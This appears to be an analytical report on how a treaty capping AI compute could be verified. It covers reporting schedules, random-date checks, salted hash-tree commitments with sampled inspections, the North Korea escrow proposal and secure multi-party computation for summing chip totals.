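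The New START data exchange broke down in 2023. Russia suspended its participation that February and did not provide the data due for 1 March. The United States withheld its own update for the same date and stopped sending notifications from 1 June, according to the State Department (2025), which described both steps as lawful countermeasures. Russia had also stopped sending data from missile test flights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026).

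The State Department still published some of the same information, but later and in less detail. In January 2025 it reported that the United States had eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles during 2024. Before the breakdown, Russia would have received notice of each elimination within days. The yearly count was public, but it came up to a year after the earliest eliminations.

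### Notice before the event

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare each year's industrial activity within 90 days of the end of that year, so chemicals that a plant makes in January may not appear in a declaration for almost 15 months. For plants that make certain listed chemicals, states also declare the coming year's plans at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later additions at least five days before they start. The OPCW can therefore plan inspections before production begins.

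The US Commerce Department proposed a similar mix for AI in September 2024, to carry out President Biden's 2023 order. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and clusters above the order's thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months. The department could then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The six-month outlook would have made up for the slow interval, because a company that planned a run half a year ahead would have had to report it before starting. But a company that planned and started a run between two reporting dates could have reported it after it began without breaking the rule.

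The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule never took effect, so companies never had to file these quarterly reports, and there is no record of how accurate their forecasts would have been.

Requiring notice before a run solves the timing problem for honest states, because inspectors can examine the plan before training starts. A cheating state would give no notice, but to prove a violation, inspectors would only have to show that a run above the threshold had taken place. Without a notice rule, they might have to argue about the run's purpose or exact size.

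Advance notice lets rivals learn about a project before it begins, and they may speed up their own. A developer could also file notices for runs it never intends to carry out, to mislead rivals or to keep its options open. Drafters could discourage such notices by requiring a second report, within five days of the planned start date, stating whether the run had begun.

### Reports for random dates

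If reporting dates are fixed, a state can comply just for those dates. With a 31 December reporting date, for example, a government above a cap on installed chips could unplug some servers in late December and reconnect them in January. If the treaty body instead drew the date at random and announced it afterwards, the state could not prepare.

If the body picks one date at random in each quarter and asks operators to account for their chips on that day, a 12-day run on 100,000 chips has a 13% chance of including a chosen date, while a 116-day run on 10,000 chips has at least an 87% chance. The IAEA's 2001 glossary uses detection probabilities of 20% and 90% as its "low" and "high" levels when planning checks. For the 12-day run, the body would need two dates a quarter to reach the low level and 17 to reach the high level.

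Even when the date falls within the run, the operator can lie, but it would have to invent a false account within days and keep it consistent with its power readings and staff rotas. The running registry that Scher and Thiergart propose for compute accounting would make lying harder. Random dates also limit how much the state exposes, since it would have to open only a few days of that registry to inspectors.

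### Schedules for different rules

A cap on single training runs needs the fastest reporting schedule, because a run can finish in days and nobody can reverse it. Notice before permitted runs, a continuously updated registry and reports on random dates all suit this rule. A quarterly statement that no run exceeded the cap would come too late to stop a violation.

For a cap on national capacity, reports every six months may be enough while a state is far below the limit. At its present rate of growth, State A would take about 19 months to reach its cap, and it could remove any excess afterwards. A state that was close to its cap or growing quickly would have to report more often. If State A's capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would reach the same cap in about three months.

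A freeze on growth depends on tracking chip movements, so states need to report large deliveries promptly and submit a yearly balance of their chips to catch small losses that add up. Under a ban on undeclared clusters, states need to give notice when construction begins, because some sites take only four months to build.

An agreement to keep two states in balance needs regular reports covering the same date, as under New START, and both governments should submit them at the same time. If one could file a month later, it would know the other's total before deciding what to declare.

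## Sealed detailed records behind a coarse report

When two governments report on the same date, each would like to see the other's figure before settling its own. Neither can do so if they exchange sealed figures first and open them afterwards. A state can use the same technique to publish only a coarse total while committing itself to a detailed list of every site and batch of chips. Inspectors choose a few entries to open, and the rest stay secret. In 1990, Richard Garwin proposed sealed declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025).

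### Committing to a list

A hash function seals the records. It turns a file of any length into a short string, usually 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the hash to the file or find two files with the same hash. A government that hands over the hash of its list can therefore prove later that it has not changed the list.

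But a short record is easy to guess. A rival that knew the address of a data centre could hash it with every chip count from one to a million and look for a match, which would take a laptop a few seconds. State A can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 US National Academies study of warhead monitoring, describes a random field that serves the same purpose.

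State A also needs to show one record without the others, so it arranges the hashes in a tree. It hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one top hash remains. Suppose its 2,000,000 chips are at 200 sites, with one record per site. It adds 56 blank records to make 256 and reaches the top hash in eight rounds of pairing. To prove that a record belongs to the list, it reveals the record, the salt and eight other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the top hash.

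The procedure for one reporting date would look like this:

1. Officials write a record for each site, with its address, its owner, the number of chips of each model, and a separate hash of their serial numbers.
2. They add the salts, build the tree, and send the signed top hash to the other parties. They also publish the total, 2,000,000 to the nearest 500,000.
3. State A and the inspectors jointly draw 20 of the 200 record numbers at random. If State A knew the numbers before it sent the top hash, it could make just those 20 records accurate.
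4. State A opens the 20 records, and the inspectors check them against the top hash.
5. The 20 sites stop all movement of chips while inspectors travel there, count the chips and compare serial numbers. The National Academies suggest a similar standstill for warhead stores.
6. The other 180 records stay sealed, and State A keeps them with their salts in case inspectors ask for more.

The opened records do not show that the chip counts in all 200 records add up to 2,000,000. To let others check the total, State A could seal the counts with the kind of commitment used in range proofs. Other parties can add these commitments together without opening them.

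### What opening 20 sites can catch

The chance that inspectors miss every false record is a product with one factor for each false record. For five, it is:

**180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 = 59%**

Opening the sealed records of 20 sites has a 41% chance of catching at least one of five false records, or a 10% chance of catching the false record if there is only one.

| False records among 200 | 20 opened | 50 opened | 100 opened |
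|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% | 99.9% |

For a single false record, the chance of detection equals the share of the list that inspectors open. State A could hide the 12,900 chips needed for a 10^26 run by understating one site, and inspectors would have to see half the country's data centres for an even chance of detecting it. Repeating a 10% draw every quarter would raise the chance of detection to 34% in a year and 81% in four years, but by then inspectors would have seen about 81% of the sites.

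Sampling works much better when a state has to spread a violation across many sites. If power readings would expose more than 1,000 extra chips at any one site, State A would need to falsify the records of 13 sites to hide 12,900 chips, and opening the records of 20 sites would have a 76% chance of catching at least one of them.

A clean sample is modest evidence of honesty. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 90% chance that State A's list is accurate and a 10% chance that it contains five false records. By the National Academies' formula, sampling 20 records and finding them all accurate would raise the rival's confidence only to 94%.

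State A might also want to hide how many sites it has. The National Academies suggest adding dummy records, but these make false records harder to catch. With 200 dummies mixed in, 20 random picks would include about ten real sites, and the chance of catching a single false record would fall to 5%.

### The escrow proposed for North Korea

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied these methods to talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites at the start. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

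Their solution divides the area around North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, each standing for roughly one square mile. Each point has its own sealed record, and the records are arranged in a tree. By their estimate, 100 to 200 records will describe a site and the rest will be empty. Outsiders cannot tell a full record from an empty one, so the tree does not reveal the number of sites.

| Stage | What the United States would learn |
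|---|---|
| Start of talks | The top hash, which discloses nothing about the sites |
| A site's record opened | Its location, type and status |
| Before an inspection | The warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium there |
| Later rounds | The same for other sites, until the whole list is open |

Each record has layers, so North Korea could reveal a site's location months before its contents. Each record also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea wrote the record after they issued the number.

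The map lets another government ask about a particular place. If the United States suspected a building, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the record for those coordinates. If the site was on the list, inspectors would visit it later. If not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

Under threshold statements alone, State A can claim, when caught with a hidden site, that it already counted the chips there. With a sealed map, it would have to open the record for that address, and a site missing from the map would prove the omission. But the rival's question would reveal what its satellites had found, and a "yes" would confirm the location of a real site. Drafters would have to limit the number of questions, or a rival could ask about every large building in the country.

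Philippe and colleagues leave several difficulties to the negotiators. North Korea might insist on opening sites that the Americans already knew about, although opening randomly chosen sites would give more confidence in the rest. Choosing at random from the map would be awkward, since only about one point in a thousand would contain a site. State A could also seal a numbered list, but would then have to prove that the list and the map agree. The escrow also assumes that North Korea would stop moving weapons between sites while satellites watched for traffic. State A could hardly stop moving chips, because it acquires 400,000 a year.

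### Keeping the record current

Perry describes a prototype for warheads that do move. When a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other side a sealed update with a mathematical proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Each update contains the hash of the previous one, so the owner cannot rewrite past updates without breaking the chain. At agreed intervals, the other side picks updates and asks to see particular fields, such as the location.

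A proof took about 37 minutes to prepare on a rented server and under 25 milliseconds to check. If State A sent an update for each of 400 chip deliveries a year, one server could easily keep up.

Opening one field can reveal the contents of another that is still sealed. In Perry's example, the United States reveals that a warhead underwent maintenance in Texas, along with the link to the previous update. Maintenance involves no transport, so Russia can deduce that the earlier update also lists Texas. The timing of updates could leak information too, since a burst of them in one week would suggest a large delivery of chips. State A could hide such bursts by sending the same number of updates every week, adding blank ones as needed.

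Operators could seal records of use in a similar way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

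The operator would have to keep the original data until the auditor made a choice, and some of it might be medical files or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods, or letting the inspecting side choose at random from the hashes so the operator has to store only a small sample.

### What completeness needs

A matching hash proves that State A has not changed its list since sealing it. Inspectors can visit sites to check whether the entries are true, but they cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. If State A left out a 201st site, every record it opened would still match the top hash, and every visit would confirm the record.

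Evidence of completeness has to come from people and records that State A does not control. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on sales records from the past few years, held by chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, with inspectors checking samples. They would add satellite images and electricity data, which governments can share more readily than most intelligence. They also suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

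Inspectors can also sample in the opposite direction, by picking chips at random from the manufacturers' records of sales to State A and asking State A to prove that each serial number is on its sealed list. If 5% of the chips sold to State A were missing from the list, 45 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. State A could falsely list a chip at a declared site, but a visit to that site could expose the lie. Neither sample would find smuggled chips that the manufacturers had recorded as sold to someone else.

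Missile silos are an easier case. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could promise to limit its silo-based missiles and prove it by showing empty silos. The state would seal a declaration, then use public random numbers to choose which silos to open to satellites. Satellites can already find fixed silos, so the state could not easily leave one out of the declaration, but there is no such check for small data centres.

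### Who holds the detail

A treaty could place the detailed list with a rival, a neutral secretariat, the declaring state or nobody at all.

| Holder | What other governments can check | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Every entry, against their own intelligence | Targeting, and exposure that outlasts the treaty |
| Neutral secretariat | The secretariat's findings | Theft, leaks and political capture |
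| Declaring state, under seal | The entries it opens | Refusal to open, and weaknesses in the cryptography |
| Nobody, with a joint calculation | The result only | False inputs and collusion |

A rival with the whole list could check it against its own intelligence without revealing what it knew. State A could never take the list back, even if the treaty collapsed. The National Academies believe confidential exchange would be enough to gain most of the security benefits, and note that governments share an interest in keeping details of weapon stores from thieves and terrorists.

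A secretariat could check everything and report only whether each state complied. However, a spy who got into its files could steal every party's list at once. Staff might also leak details to their home governments, and the strongest members could gain control of the body. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would control it from the start.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips to act as a trusted third party, reporting on compliance without revealing the work being done. The devices' enclosures would have to withstand tampering by determined governments. Ansari writes that privacy-preserving verification does not yet exist "at governance grade".

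If State A keeps its own list under seal, a rival has only the hashes and the opened records when the treaty ends. But State A could refuse to open a record, or claim to have lost the salt. Drafters would have to treat either as a violation, since a state that cheated could otherwise always avoid exposure this way.

The effect of a breakthrough in code-breaking depends on how State A seals the list. If it hands over encrypted records and keeps the keys, the rival holds the whole list. Someone who broke the encryption in twenty years could read it, and many of the addresses would still be correct. If it hands over only a hash of a long, salted record, the rival cannot rebuild the record, because the hash does not contain enough information. But a weak hash function would let State A prepare two lists with the same hash and decide later which one to show.

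A hash function thought to be secure can later be broken. The National Academies described the American standard SHA-1 as secure in 2005, and researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions and resealing old records when doubts arise. Perry's prototype combines an American function with a Russian one, so each government needs to trust only its own.

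### Adding up totals that nobody sees

Several states can also calculate a joint figure without revealing their inputs to each other. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes this method, called secure multi-party computation, using the example of a group that calculates the result of a vote without sharing individual votes.

Suppose State A has 2 million chips, State B has 5 million and State C has 1 million, and they want to know their combined stock. They count like an odometer that returns to zero after 100 million. Each state splits its total into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The figures are in millions:

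| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum on the odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's total | 61.2 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| State B's total | 38.1 | 47.7 | 19.2 | 5.0 |
| State C's total | 72.9 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum that the holder announces | 72.2 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 8.0 |

Each state announces only the sum of the parts it holds. The three announcements add up to 208 million, which the odometer shows as 8 million, the correct total. State B has seen one part of State A's number, 24.5 million, which is consistent with any total State A might have. States could get the same result by encrypting their totals with a method that allows encrypted numbers to be added, and arranging the keys so that they can decrypt the sum only by working together.

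A joint sum would suit a worldwide cap on compute, but it can't keep two states' figures secret from each other, because each can subtract its own from the sum. With three states, any two can pool their figures to find the third's. The United States and China could instead use a joint calculation that produces only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether either has more than 20% more chips than the other. They could then check a treaty that fixes a balance between them without either needing to know the other's total.

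The calculation cannot detect a false input, so each state would first have to seal its list, prove that the number it entered matched the list, and let inspectors sample the records. No governments seem to have calculated a treaty figure this way.

### Whether a secretive state would accept sealed lists

A secretive government may be unwilling to compile even a sealed list. Officials would have to gather every site into one file, which would be a better target for spies than records scattered among companies. Governments can usually dismiss a leaked document as a forgery, but if a defector brought out the list with its salts, anyone could authenticate it against the top hash that State A had signed.

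The National Academies consider early commitment an advantage because a government has to decide at the outset whether to tell the truth, which makes later cheating harder. A government that wants to keep its options open could refuse for the same reason. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, observed that most states were still reluctant to make baseline declarations of warheads. Russia declined even to discuss a 1995 American proposal to exchange stockpile data confidentially, although the two presidents had agreed in principle to such an exchange. The proposal did not involve sealing, so it is unclear whether cryptography would have changed Russia's answer.

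Nuclear history also gives some grounds for optimism. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A compute treaty could start by requiring sealed records for data centres above 10 megawatts, which rivals can probably find anyway, and later extend the requirement to smaller and military sites.

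If governments waited to seal detailed records until they trusted each other, they would have no reliable record of the years before. State A could seal a list now and open it ten years later, when the old addresses and chip counts might matter less. If it wrote the list only then, inspectors would have no hash to show that the figures were ten years old.
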